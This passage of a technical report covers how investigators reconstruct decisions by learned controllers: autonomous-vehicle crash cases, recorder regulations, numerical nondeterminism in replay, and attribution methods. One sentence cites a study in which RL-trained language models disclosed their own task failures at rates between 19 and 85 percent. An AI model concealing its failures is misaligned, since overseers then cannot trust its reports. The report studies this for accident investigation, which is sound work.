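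These figures are enough for a rough counterfactual. Removing only the one-second delay would have achieved little, because by then the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision and the software would not have braked hard anyway. Suppose instead that it had braked at once, simply to soften the impact. Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could build up to 5 m/s³, so after *t* seconds the car would have lost

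$$\Delta v = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times t^2 = 2.5\,t^2 \text{ metres per second.}$$

Even without the delay, the car would have covered the remaining 22 metres or so in 1.24 seconds, slowing by 3.8 m/s. It would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, or slightly less because it was already braking gently for a planned turn. The repeated loss of tracking history in the preceding four seconds therefore probably mattered more than the delay.

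Uber gave NTSB investigators data from the whole 39-minute drive and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The investigators could check the data on the car's motion against a separate record from Volvo's control modules, and the two agreed. The Volvo modules had no information about what Uber's software had detected, so NTSB relied on Uber for that, as it did for the reasons behind rules such as the braking delay.

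The manufacturers also ran the more elaborate counterfactual tests. Uber said its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). Volvo simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her walking speed and angle, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, and both companies had an interest in the results. An outsider could have built a simulation like Volvo's, but would have needed Uber's software to repeat Uber's test.

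The timeline lists each classification but doesn't show why the system classified the same person as a vehicle at one moment and an unknown object at the next. Uber fixed the most harmful consequence without knowing the reason, by keeping the tracking history when a classification changes. Investigators of a plant may also find a fix without explaining the model's decisions if the decisive fault is in the ordinary code around the model.

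### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). According to Smart Cities Dive, the taxi struck her at 18.6 mph. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why the car had moved on. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the three errors Exponent identified. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Pulling out of traffic is a reasonable response to a minor scrape, so the manoeuvre made some sense given the software's assessment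 of the collision. An investigator with only a record of the car's movements might have blamed the planning code.

Exponent needed Cruise's internal data to distinguish these errors. Outsiders can read Exponent's findings but can't rerun the decision to see, for example, whether a correct estimate of the point of impact would have been enough to stop the car.

Cruise also failed to tell regulators plainly what it knew. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledges that this was partly because the department believed the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise had a 45-second video of the dragging. Electrek (2024) reports that the company tried to send regulators the full video but that, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, they received only part of it because of connection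 problems. Those problems don't explain why nobody at Cruise described the dragging to them.

Cruise commissioned the Quinn Emanuel report. A company that commissions its own investigation can be candid, but it also decides which questions the investigators ask. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. GM's role therefore remains largely unexplained. When Cruise released the report to the public, it noted that a judge had directed it to attach the report to a settlement motion in proceedings before California's utilities regulator.

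### The missing Tesla data

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a dropped phone. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on. The car hit a parked SUV, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

After a crash, a Tesla's computer packs its Autopilot data into a single file, called a snapshot, and sends it to Tesla. The company can use the snapshot to make a video showing what the software detected and commanded. When Benavides's family and Angulo sued and asked for this data, Tesla said it had never received the snapshot.

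According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Tesla had searched its servers using one identifier for the car's Autopilot computer and another for the trip, and found camera video and some logs but no snapshot. The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers, which the plaintiffs obtained in August 2024 and inspected jointly with Tesla in October. Tesla again produced no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the whole snapshot from the same hardware. They also found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash, and Tesla admitted having had the data from the start.

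FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* quotes a Washington Post story reporting that a hacker known as greentheonly, one of the people who examined a copy of the data, found the key data within minutes on a laptop in a Starbucks. Tesla described the recovery methods as "unconventional and untested", which may be a fair reason for its engineers not to have tried them on the car, but doesn't explain why they could not find the copy on their own servers.

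The plaintiffs accused Tesla of trying to delete the evidence. Judge Beth Bloom was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld or destroyed anything, but she found it negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs for recovering and evaluating the snapshot. It remains unclear why Tesla's searches missed a file that had reached its servers. Investigators initially lose access to a file whether it was deleted or innocently misindexed, and in this case the remedy was a second copy in police storage. If the car's owner had scrapped the wreck, Tesla's mistaken answer would probably have stood.

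The recovered data also changed what the parties could argue about. The plaintiffs contended that additional logs would show that the car's radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away, almost four seconds before impact at 62 mph. If so, investigators would have to explain why Autopilot did not respond. A record of detections and commands can narrow down the possible explanations, but testing them would require a counterfactual replay with Tesla's own software.

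In August 2025, a jury found McGee mostly to blame but held Tesla partly responsible, leaving the company liable for $243 million. Tesla later argued that evidence about the missing data was irrelevant and prejudicial and had misled the jury (Fortune, 2025). Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed briefs supporting it in July. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending.

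The format of the data can also be an obstacle. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that, in another case, a Florida state judge penalised Tesla for handing over test documents late and in a form that made them "virtually useless to the plaintiffs".

### Two Ford crashes with the same software

The evidence can vary greatly between two crashes of the same model of car, as it did in the crashes covered by NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Two Ford Mustang Mach-Es ran into stationary vehicles on highways at night without braking, in San Antonio on 24 February 2024 and in Philadelphia on 3 March. Three people died. Both drivers were using the same version of BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road.

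Each car had a module meant to store what its sensors detected, but the one in the San Antonio car recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the impact might have cut the module's power. Data from other modules showed that the car had not requested emergency braking, but investigators could not establish what the camera and radar had detected or with how much confidence.

In the Philadelphia crash, the module worked. Two seconds before impact, the software was tracking a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, it reported no vehicle, although an image the car stored one second before impact shows another car about 30 metres (100 feet) ahead in the same lane. At 0.4 seconds, the software reported a stationary vehicle 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking required 5.

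Ford attributed the lack of braking to the general limits of current sensors when a car approaches a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the software missed this particular car. The stored images don't allow a proper replay either, because the module kept only one image a second at 160 by 120 pixels, which is probably much less than the software received.

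A simpler rule explains why the cruise control did not slow the cars. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores vehicles it has never detected moving, to avoid braking for bridges and signs. Both cars were travelling over 70 mph. The owner's manual does not mention the rule, so investigators had to learn it from Ford.

The driver-monitoring records are a good reason to store the software's inputs as well as its conclusions. In the five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The software still rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence, because a glance of 0.2 seconds reset its distraction timer. In Philadelphia, it rated the driver attentive with high confidence, but a camera image showed her holding up a dark object, probably a phone, in front of her. If the cars had stored only the software's ratings, investigators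 would have believed that both drivers were watching the road.

Police could read the airbag modules themselves, but the NTSB needed Ford to retrieve and decrypt the data from the BlueCruise and driver-monitoring modules. In the second case, Ford used a tool that is not commercially available. Ford learned of one crash from an online forum two weeks later and of the other from the investigators after a month, because its routine data transmissions did not include whether the airbags had deployed.

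Manufacturers must report serious crashes involving such systems to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes, about 85 percent of the total, mostly because its cars automatically send crash data to the company. NTSB suspects that many crashes of other makes go unreported. Tesla's high count is therefore partly a result of better data, and safety comparisons between different vendors' learned controllers should take this into account.

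### What vehicle recorders must store

The event data recorder, usually part of the airbag module, is the only source of data used in these investigations whose contents are set by American rules. The rule, 49 CFR Part 563, does not require manufacturers to install one, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5 percent of passenger vehicles from the 2021 model year have the capability. A recorder must store data such as the car's speed, use of the brake and accelerator, seat-belt status, airbag deployment and change of speed in the impact. Its pre-crash record traditionally covered five seconds at two readings a second, but in December 2024 NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second for future vehicles. The rule requires no data about automation, so a recorder can comply without showing whether BlueCruise was on.

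UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on a motorway without constant supervision. It applies in countries that have adopted it, and the United States has not. The regulation requires a "data storage system for automated driving" that logs when the lane-keeping system was switched on or off, when and why it prompted the driver to take over, and when the driver overrode it. It also logs emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and serious failures. Each entry must include the date and the time to the second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version in use.

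This is enough to establish who was driving, which is the log's main purpose and often the first thing a court wants to know. Such a log would have done little to explain the Tempe crash. It would have shown when Uber's system took over, when the safety driver grabbed the wheel and that a collision followed, but none of the classifications in the table above. Because its entries are timed only to the second, it also could not have shown how long a 0.3-second change lasted.

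Neither regulation requires the sensor data, the list of detected objects or the model file that an investigator would need to replay a decision. Proposals for robot recorders at least allow for sensor readings. In a new recommendation to NHTSA that is closer to the UN approach, NTSB asks for a record of when automation was available and engaged, when it did not activate on request, what alerts it gave and which faults occurred. With such a rule, police could establish without the manufacturer's cooperation whether a system was on, provided they could read the data. They still could not have found out why the software failed to detect the car in Philadelphia.

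### How far this applies to grids and plants

Car crashes are easier to investigate in one respect, because one company usually combines the car's sensors, software and logs into a single system. Uber could supply one set of data covering everything from the first radar detection to the steering. In a plant, the level transmitter, PLC, historian and learned policy may come from four suppliers, with different clocks and file formats, and the policy may run on a fifth company's servers. An investigator would have to negotiate with each company, and any of them could make an honest indexing mistake like Tesla's.

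Having several suppliers also lets investigators check one company's data against another's. In Tempe, Volvo's modules independently confirmed part of Uber's data. A plant offers many more such checks. If a vendor's log shows a pump running at full speed, the electricity meter and the downstream flow should be consistent with that. These checks verify a command's physical effects much better than the reasoning behind it, so a plant could confirm a vendor's record of what happened and still depend on the vendor to find out why.

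The duration of the event matters more. The software's errors in Tempe all happened within 5.6 seconds, and a collision is a clear trigger for saving data. But even a 20-second record would miss the frozen voltage in the invented battery case. The real chiller policy issued a command every 300 seconds, so a randomly timed five-second recording would have a one-in-sixty chance of containing a decision. A sensor that drifts over months may never trigger a recorder. Plants therefore need continuous records of inputs.

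A recorder should also keep running after the first sign of trouble. Ford's driver-monitoring module saves one second of data after an impact, which would have been too little to understand what Cruise's car did to the woman after hitting her. Similarly, a learned controller in a plant might restart a pump after a trip because it misidentified the cause. Investigators would then need the inputs to both the first decision and the restart.

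Shared control is harder to investigate in a plant than in a car. In Tempe, one safety driver shared control with one program, and investigators had video of her face and records from her phone. Even so, a slight communication delay left it unclear whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before she took the wheel. In a plant, operators on two shifts, several conventional loops and a learned policy may all affect the same tank over a day. Investigators would need a log of who or what had authority over each setpoint, and when that authority changed. Regulation No. 157 could be a useful model for this log, though a plant's version would have to cover more than two possible sources of control.

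Unlike people injured by a car, plant operators can arrange access to evidence before they buy the controller. A contract can require the vendor to supply a tool that decodes the logs, keep every model version that has controlled the plant, and let an independent investigator run those versions on recorded inputs. The operator should also store its own copy of the logs. In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs found the data because the police had kept the car's computers for more than five years, though no one had planned this as a backup.

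## Experiments on whether the same model and inputs give the same output

A replay can fail even when the plant has kept everything it requires, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. Neural networks commonly use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, this format can represent only multiples of 8, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing:

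$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0, \qquad (100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1.$$

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows a program adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and getting 102 different results. A network's output can depend on anywhere from a few hundred to many billions of additions. A replay will match to the last bit only if the computer rounds at the same points as before.

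### The same model on different processors

Processors split long sums into parts to save time. Four cores each add a quarter of the numbers and then combine the four subtotals. Eight cores combine eight subtotals, which changes the rounding. Within a core, vector instructions process several numbers at once, and how many depends on the processor's generation.

In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran the same trained image-recognition networks on the same inputs across 75 combinations of processor, core count and memory. They used the same version of the TensorFlow library each time and ran it in containers (packages that hold a program together with its libraries). They still got up to 26 different outputs for a single model and input.

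On the 64 machines without a graphics processor (GPU), repeated runs on the same machine always gave the same output. Across these machines, each model gave between 3 and 16 different outputs, and the team traced the differences mainly to vector instructions and core counts. On the 11 machines with GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs changed from run to run. At the start of a session, TensorFlow timed several algorithms for each layer of the network and chose the fastest, and a single timing can depend on what else the computer is doing. In 33 sessions on one GPU, it chose six different sequences of algorithms, which gave four different outputs. If a plant restarts a controller of this kind after an accident, the choice of algorithms made before the accident may be lost.

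Reduced precision can hide these differences or make them worse. When Schlögl and colleagues converted one network from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, the number of different outputs fell from nine to three, because coarser rounding erased some of the differences. Converting the network to 64-bit numbers instead left four different outputs. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can noticeably change a language model's answers, and its example uses a 16-bit format.

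To reproduce a controller's arithmetic, investigators need both the model file and the program that ran it. Engineers often move trained networks between programs in a format called ONNX, which, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), leaves out implementation details that affect rounding.

### Language models on shared servers

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large language model developed in China. It set the temperature to zero, so the model always picked the most probable next token (a word or part of one). The 1,000 responses included 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

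Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model's answers to the same input varied because the batch size varied. A server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, and its kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication, divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. A user's answer therefore depended on how many other requests the server was handling. Many engineers had blamed the GPU's parallel cores, which can finish in an unpredictable order and add their results in that order, but the lab found that this does not happen in a language model's normal calculation. With kernels that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of these kernels took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

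An operator can also record the batch size instead of changing the kernels. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran unmodified software on rented NVIDIA GPUs. The outputs matched to the last bit when the GPU model, parameters, software versions, division of work among GPUs and batch size were all the same. Cankaya then varied these conditions separately.

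| Change | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Another card of the same GPU model | None |
| CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 (NVIDIA's GPU software) | None on the GPU tested |
| CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 | Internal values changed by 1 to 5 percent |
| Different text in the other requests | None |
| Different number of requests in the batch | Usually a small change |

Some models with compressed integer parameters were exceptions. Their kernels added results in whatever order the cores finished, so even a complete record of the settings could not have guaranteed an exact replay.

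The most relevant result for a plant is that the major-version CUDA update changed the results and the minor one did not. But Cankaya attributes the match after the minor update to a lack of relevant changes for the GPU tested, so a minor update does not guarantee the same results. The safe course is to replay some old decisions after every update.

A vendor's "deterministic mode" needs the same check. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested such modes in two widely used servers, vLLM and SGLang. With a Llama model, three of the four configurations gave matching outputs in every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches in every type of test. One vLLM configuration gave matching outputs in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the server processed the prompt in pieces of different sizes. Qin and colleagues also built their own server, proved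 that its scheduling and kernels preserve the result, and got matching outputs in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The proof assumes that the compiler is correct.

Batching can affect a learned controller's output if its vendor runs many customers' policies on one server. It could also affect a controller running alone on a server. For example, the chiller policy scored about 100,000 candidate actions for each decision. If its software had split them into batches according to free memory, the scores could have shifted slightly between runs.

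### Small policies on fixed processors

A small policy running alone on one processor avoids most of these problems. It handles one set of inputs at a time, and its compiled program can add numbers in a fixed order. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) describes forty such policies, which balance a pole on a cart or fly a quadrotor. The developers converted them to C code and ran them on a microcontroller. The slowest needed 0.26 milliseconds per decision, about 2.5 percent of the time available, and none used more than 7.5 kilobytes of permanent memory. The paper doesn't measure repeatability, but code this simple has little need to divide sums among cores or choose algorithms at start-up.

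In *From Compression to Deployment* (2026), a small network that recognises human activities from motion data gave bit-equivalent predictions on two microcontrollers of very different design. Neither chip had hardware for floating-point arithmetic, so the same software determined the rounding on both. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports that 200 repetitions of a matrix multiplication on Apple's neural-network accelerator gave identical results, and that the batch size made no difference.

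Rebuilding the program can still introduce small differences in its output. As Cankaya notes, the common standard for floating-point arithmetic fixes the results of addition and multiplication but not of functions such as exponentials, so another mathematics library may give a different last digit. A compiler can also merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. Operators should archive the compiled program along with its source code.

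Nobody appears to have published a replay test of a learned controller in a grid or process plant. Experiments in other fields and the way the arithmetic works suggest that small policies will probably give identical outputs when replayed. An operator could easily check this by replaying a day's decisions on a spare controller.

### When rounding changes the action

Most rounding differences are harmless. In one example from Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors identified a picture as a shirt with a confidence of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor did so with 0.98742346. In another, the Intel processors identified the picture as a shirt with a confidence of 0.50000011, but the AMD processor identified it as a coat with 0.49999996. The team found that such reversals were rare with natural images, although they could produce them by searching for artificial images.

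A policy that chooses the option with the best score can change its choice in the same way. If rounding can alter each score by at most ε, it can reverse a choice only when the margin *m* between the two best scores satisfies

$$m \le 2\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the chiller policy predicts that one chiller will use 140.0 kilowatts and two will use 140.4, and that rounding changes each prediction by at most 0.001 kilowatts. Rounding can then change the difference between the predictions by at most 0.002 kilowatts, which is too little to reverse a choice with a margin of 0.4. If the replay selects two chillers when the record shows one, something else is wrong, such as an input, a limit or the model version. An investigator can use this test when a vendor dismisses a failed replay as a rounding error.

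Near ties between options may be common in some models. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) describes a model that assigns each image of a robot to one of a set of codes. Of 10,240 assignments, 2.5 to 8 percent differed between two types of NVIDIA GPU. The image classifiers changed their answers much less often, perhaps because their categories were further apart. A near tie is dangerous when the actions are very different. A policy that chooses among thousands of similar setpoints may change its choice often, but usually to a setpoint close to the original.

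### Differences that grow through feedback

In a running plant, a slightly different command produces slightly different measurements, which affect the next command. If the loop is unstable, an initial difference $\delta_0$ grows roughly exponentially while it remains small:

$$|\delta_t| \approx |\delta_0|\,e^{\lambda t} = |\delta_0|\,g^t,$$

where *t* counts control cycles, *g* is the growth factor per cycle and λ, its logarithm, is called the Lyapunov exponent. When λ is negative, the difference dies away. Suppose two runs of the invented grid battery start with voltages that differ by 0.0000001 percentage points, and the difference grows by 10 percent per cycle. After 170 cycles it is

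$$10^{-7} \times 1.1^{170} \approx 1.1 \text{ percentage points},$$

which could be enough to decide whether a relay trips. The battery policy acts every second, so this would take less than three minutes. At the chiller policy's pace of one decision every five minutes, the same growth would take about 14 hours.

A policy that performs well can still make a loop unstable. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated λ for policies from three learning algorithms in seven simulated tasks. In simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, two of the algorithms produced policies that shrank small differences over time. In walking and running tasks, all three produced policies that amplified them. Changing one walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees clearly changed its behaviour after 50 steps. λ was zero when no policy was acting, so the instability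 came from the policy's interaction with the body it controlled. Large water tanks and buildings damp many disturbances that would upset a walking robot, so λ should be lower for them, but an engineer would have to measure it.

Rounding differences alone can make two runs of the same model diverge. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) describes a test in which the same learned policy controlled a simulated robot arm, with the same random seed and starting position, on two computers with the same type of GPU but different main processors. The simulator's internal state differed after the first step. The images the policy received differed at step 54, its actions at step 58, and the recorded outcome at step 88. The internal state diverged in all ten of the benchmark's tasks, and the policy's actions diverged in five. Repeated runs on one machine were identical.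 In a second benchmark, changing the main processor had no effect in 50 comparisons, but changing the GPU did.

Feedback is much less of a problem when an investigator replays recorded decisions one at a time. Each decision starts from recorded inputs, so an error in the replayed command cannot affect the next measurement. An error can still grow through the controller's internal memory if the replay has to rebuild that memory from an earlier restart. Regular snapshots of the memory limit this growth.

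In counterfactual replay, the plant model has to calculate the new inputs, and the simulator may add variation of its own. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUSimBench* that some GPU-based robot simulators gave noticeably different results from identical starting conditions. *PhysLDM* (2026) explains that, with soft objects, the GPU adds forces in a different order in each run, which creates tiny discrepancies that chaotic motion amplifies. Many engineering simulators run on ordinary processors and may be exactly repeatable, but a single run is still unreliable if the loop is unstable. An investigator should therefore repeat the counterfactual with slightly varied starting values. If a correct voltage reading prevents the battery accident in 990 of 1,000 runs, the conclusion is strong, but if it does so in only 550, relying on a single successful run would have been misleading.

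### Silent hardware faults

A processor can also make an error without reporting it, for example when one bit in memory changes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists hardware errors as one of six obstacles to repeating a network's calculation exactly. The effect of a changed bit depends on its position. If a 32-bit number has the value 0.5, changing its last bit alters the value by 0.00000006, while changing the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A safety layer would probably stop a command that large, but it might pass a wrong setpoint within the permitted range.

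Larger networks seem more vulnerable to hardware errors. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems* (2021) describes tests in which researchers deliberately introduced errors into the hardware running several networks. With 16 errors in a run, about 70 percent of the results from an object-detection network were wrong, while a much smaller network was rarely affected. Sixteen errors per run is an artificial stress test, so it doesn't show how often hardware errors would occur in a controller in service.

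A temporary fault will not recur during a replay, so an accurate record may look false. If one decision fails to replay but thousands before and after it match, it is reasonable to suspect a fault, but someone could have altered that entry. Running the policy on two processors and logging any disagreement would help distinguish a fault from tampering.

### Reproducing training

To reproduce a decision, investigators need the stored parameters but don't have to reproduce the training. They do have to reproduce it if the parameters are lost, if the policy was still learning between two saved checkpoints, or if they want to know whether particular training data caused the harmful behaviour.

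Training is much harder to repeat. Henderson and colleagues (2018) showed that changing only the random seed could make the same reinforcement-learning algorithm look significantly better or worse. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports on a language model trained with reinforcement learning in six configurations, which used the same seed and differed only in how the software divided each batch of data into smaller portions. The resulting models solved between 33 and 46 percent of their tasks, but the rate at which they disclosed their failures ranged from 19 to 85 percent. Retrained controllers might likewise save similar amounts of energy but respond very differently to a frozen sensor.

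Saving all the experience that a policy learned from does not ensure that retraining will reproduce that policy. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) examines attempts to repeat a language model's training from its stored responses. Once rounding makes the new model differ from the original, it is learning from responses that another model produced. One term in the learning rule then pushes the new model further from the original, so small discrepancies can grow with each update. Other learning rules may behave better, but this is a risk for anyone reconstructing a policy from a checkpoint and hundreds of logged updates.

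Training can be repeated exactly if the operator prepares for it. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* reports that training resumed from a saved state gave bit-identical results, except when it moved between two GPU designs. Cankaya notes that some training kernels add numbers in an unpredictable order, but deterministic alternatives exist. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang and a partner project have achieved fully reproducible reinforcement learning. An operator who does not save every version of a learning policy should use such methods from the start.

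To test whether bad data caused the behaviour, investigators would have to train several models with the suspect data and several without, then compare how often each group gives the harmful command. Repeating the training exactly would not be enough, because removing the data changes every later update. One model of each kind would prove very little given a spread like 19 to 85 percent.

### Choosing a remedy

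Deterministic kernels are a performance problem mainly for busy language-model servers. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling ten ordinary requests lost 56 percent of its total output when it received one more that required a deterministic answer. *CoRun* (2026) found that one type of deterministic matrix multiplication could take up to 36 times as long as the standard version. It instead fills up batches to a constant size, so that the ordinary kernels add numbers in the same order each time. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batches, and its guarantee holds only while the hardware and software stay the same. A small controller has far more time to spare. The slowest robot policy on the microcontroller could take ten times as long and still use only a quarter of the time allowed.

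Fixed-point arithmetic replaces floating-point numbers with scaled integers. Integer addition is exact unless the total exceeds the available range, so the order of addition doesn't matter. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical outputs from a language model run this way on two processor families. In an image test, the integer and floating-point versions selected the same pixels, but their raw scores differed by up to 0.049. An integer version is therefore a slightly different model, so a plant must test it before use, and an investigator cannot substitute it afterwards for a floating-point model that the plant ran. Conversion can also fail. The small activity-recognition network did not work in pure 16-bit integer arithmetic without retraining. Every implementation must also round scaled results the same way. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes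 equal 7* (2021), an engineer's account of neural networks on Android phones, describes integer results that varied between drivers.

Containers preserve library versions, but the 26 different outputs in the 2023 experiment all came from containers, so operators also need to keep a processor of the same model. It need not be the original, which the accident may have destroyed, because different cards of the same GPU model gave the same results in Cankaya's tests. Spare processors eventually fail. A possible substitute is Cankaya's program, which runs on an ordinary processor and reproduced, bit for bit, the results of four types of NVIDIA GPU on the tested parts of a language model. Building it required detailed knowledge of the chips and a 4-gigabyte table for a single function, so keeping two spare controllers will usually be cheaper.

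Logging outputs takes the least effort and is useful with any of the other methods. The log should contain the proposed action and the scores of the leading options at full precision, because a value that a data historian has rounded to two decimals cannot confirm an exact match. A hash of the internal results takes very little space and can confirm a match, but it can't show how large a mismatch is. If exact replay is unavailable, *TAO* (2025) describes how to check each operation against its own tolerance and trace a dispute to a single operation. If the controller calls a model on a vendor's server, *Retriever* (2026) recommends storing the model's answers and using them in the replay.

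Full-precision outputs can also help verify a vendor's account of the hardware. In the 2023 experiment, each GPU's output was unique among the machines tested, and *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar differences to identify the system behind a language model's answers. This method would not work for a tiny policy that gives the same result on every chip.

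None of these records guarantees a successful replay. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the settings it lists for exact replay as necessary controls that make failures easier to diagnose. An operator can find gaps early by replaying a sample of the previous day's decisions every night. If a driver update changes the results, engineers will find out the next morning, while the old driver is still available.

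## Experiments on explaining why a controller chose an action

A successful replay shows that a model would give the same command again, but not why. To find out why, researchers estimate which inputs mattered, copy the policy into a form people can read, trace its behaviour back to its training, or change one thing and run the model again. Experiments have exposed weaknesses in all four methods, and estimating which inputs mattered has the longest record of failed tests.

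### Which inputs influenced the action

Attribution methods give each input a score for its influence on the output. The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the action changes when one input changes slightly:

$$g_j(s) = \left|\frac{\partial \pi(s)}{\partial s_j}\right|,$$

where π(*s*) is the policy's action for the inputs *s*. When the inputs are the pixels of an image, researchers usually display the scores as a heat map, or saliency map.

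A gradient can miss an input that determined the action. In the hypothetical battery accident, the policy ordered full discharge because the price was high and a frozen reading of 96 percent made the voltage look low. If the policy gives the same order for every reading between 95 and 97 percent, the gradient with respect to voltage is zero, even though correcting the reading to 106 percent would have reversed the decision.

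Shapley values avoid this problem because they compare the action with and without an input. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit fairly among the players. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for an input *i*:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr].$$

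*F* is the set of all inputs, *C* is any subset of *F* without *i*, and *v*(*C*) is the policy's average output when only the inputs in *C* are known. If the inputs become known one at a time, φ is the change in *v* when input *i* becomes known, averaged over every possible order.

Suppose that the battery policy depends only on voltage and price, and that any unknown input is replaced with an ordinary value. The policy discharges 2 megawatts if it receives both the low voltage and the high price, and otherwise nothing. Revealing the voltage adds 2 megawatts if the price is already known and nothing if it isn't, so the voltage's Shapley value is the average, 1 megawatt. The price also gets 1 megawatt. These scores are correct, but an investigator can't tell from them that the voltage was false and the price was real. The scores also depend on what replaces an unknown input. If the replacements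 are the true values at that moment, 106 percent for voltage and the high price, voltage gets the full 2 megawatts and price gets nothing.

The battery policy's 500 inputs form about 3 × 10<sup>150</sup> subsets, too many to compute its Shapley values exactly, so Beechey and Şimşek train neural networks to estimate them. They prove that ideal training would give exact values for every state the policy visits. Accidents tend to happen in states that a policy rarely visits, and the estimates are likely to be worst there because the networks have seen few examples.

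Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, applied both gradients and Shapley values to a policy for controlling air compressors, which they trained in a simulation of a tool factory's compressor system. Both methods ranked air pressure as the most important input in every configuration. They mostly agreed on the other inputs, but in one configuration they disagreed about whether the demand forecast mattered more than the current level of one compressor. It makes physical sense for pressure to matter most, but nobody knew the correct ranking in advance, so the agreement is only moderate evidence that the methods work.

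The team also examined a policy after only five rounds of training. Its Shapley values ranked a compressor's level as more important than the pressure, and Bezold and colleagues conclude that explanations are informative only for reasonably competent policies. But the odd ranking may have accurately described a bad policy, and investigators are more likely than developers to be examining one.

Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, reject Shapley values for reinforcement learning altogether. They argue that a policy's behaviour depends on sequences of states and actions, which makes scores for separate inputs unstable. This is a good objection to using such scores to explain a month's earnings, but a weaker one for a single command, because the policy computes that command from its current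 inputs and any internal memory.

### How attribution methods have fared in tests

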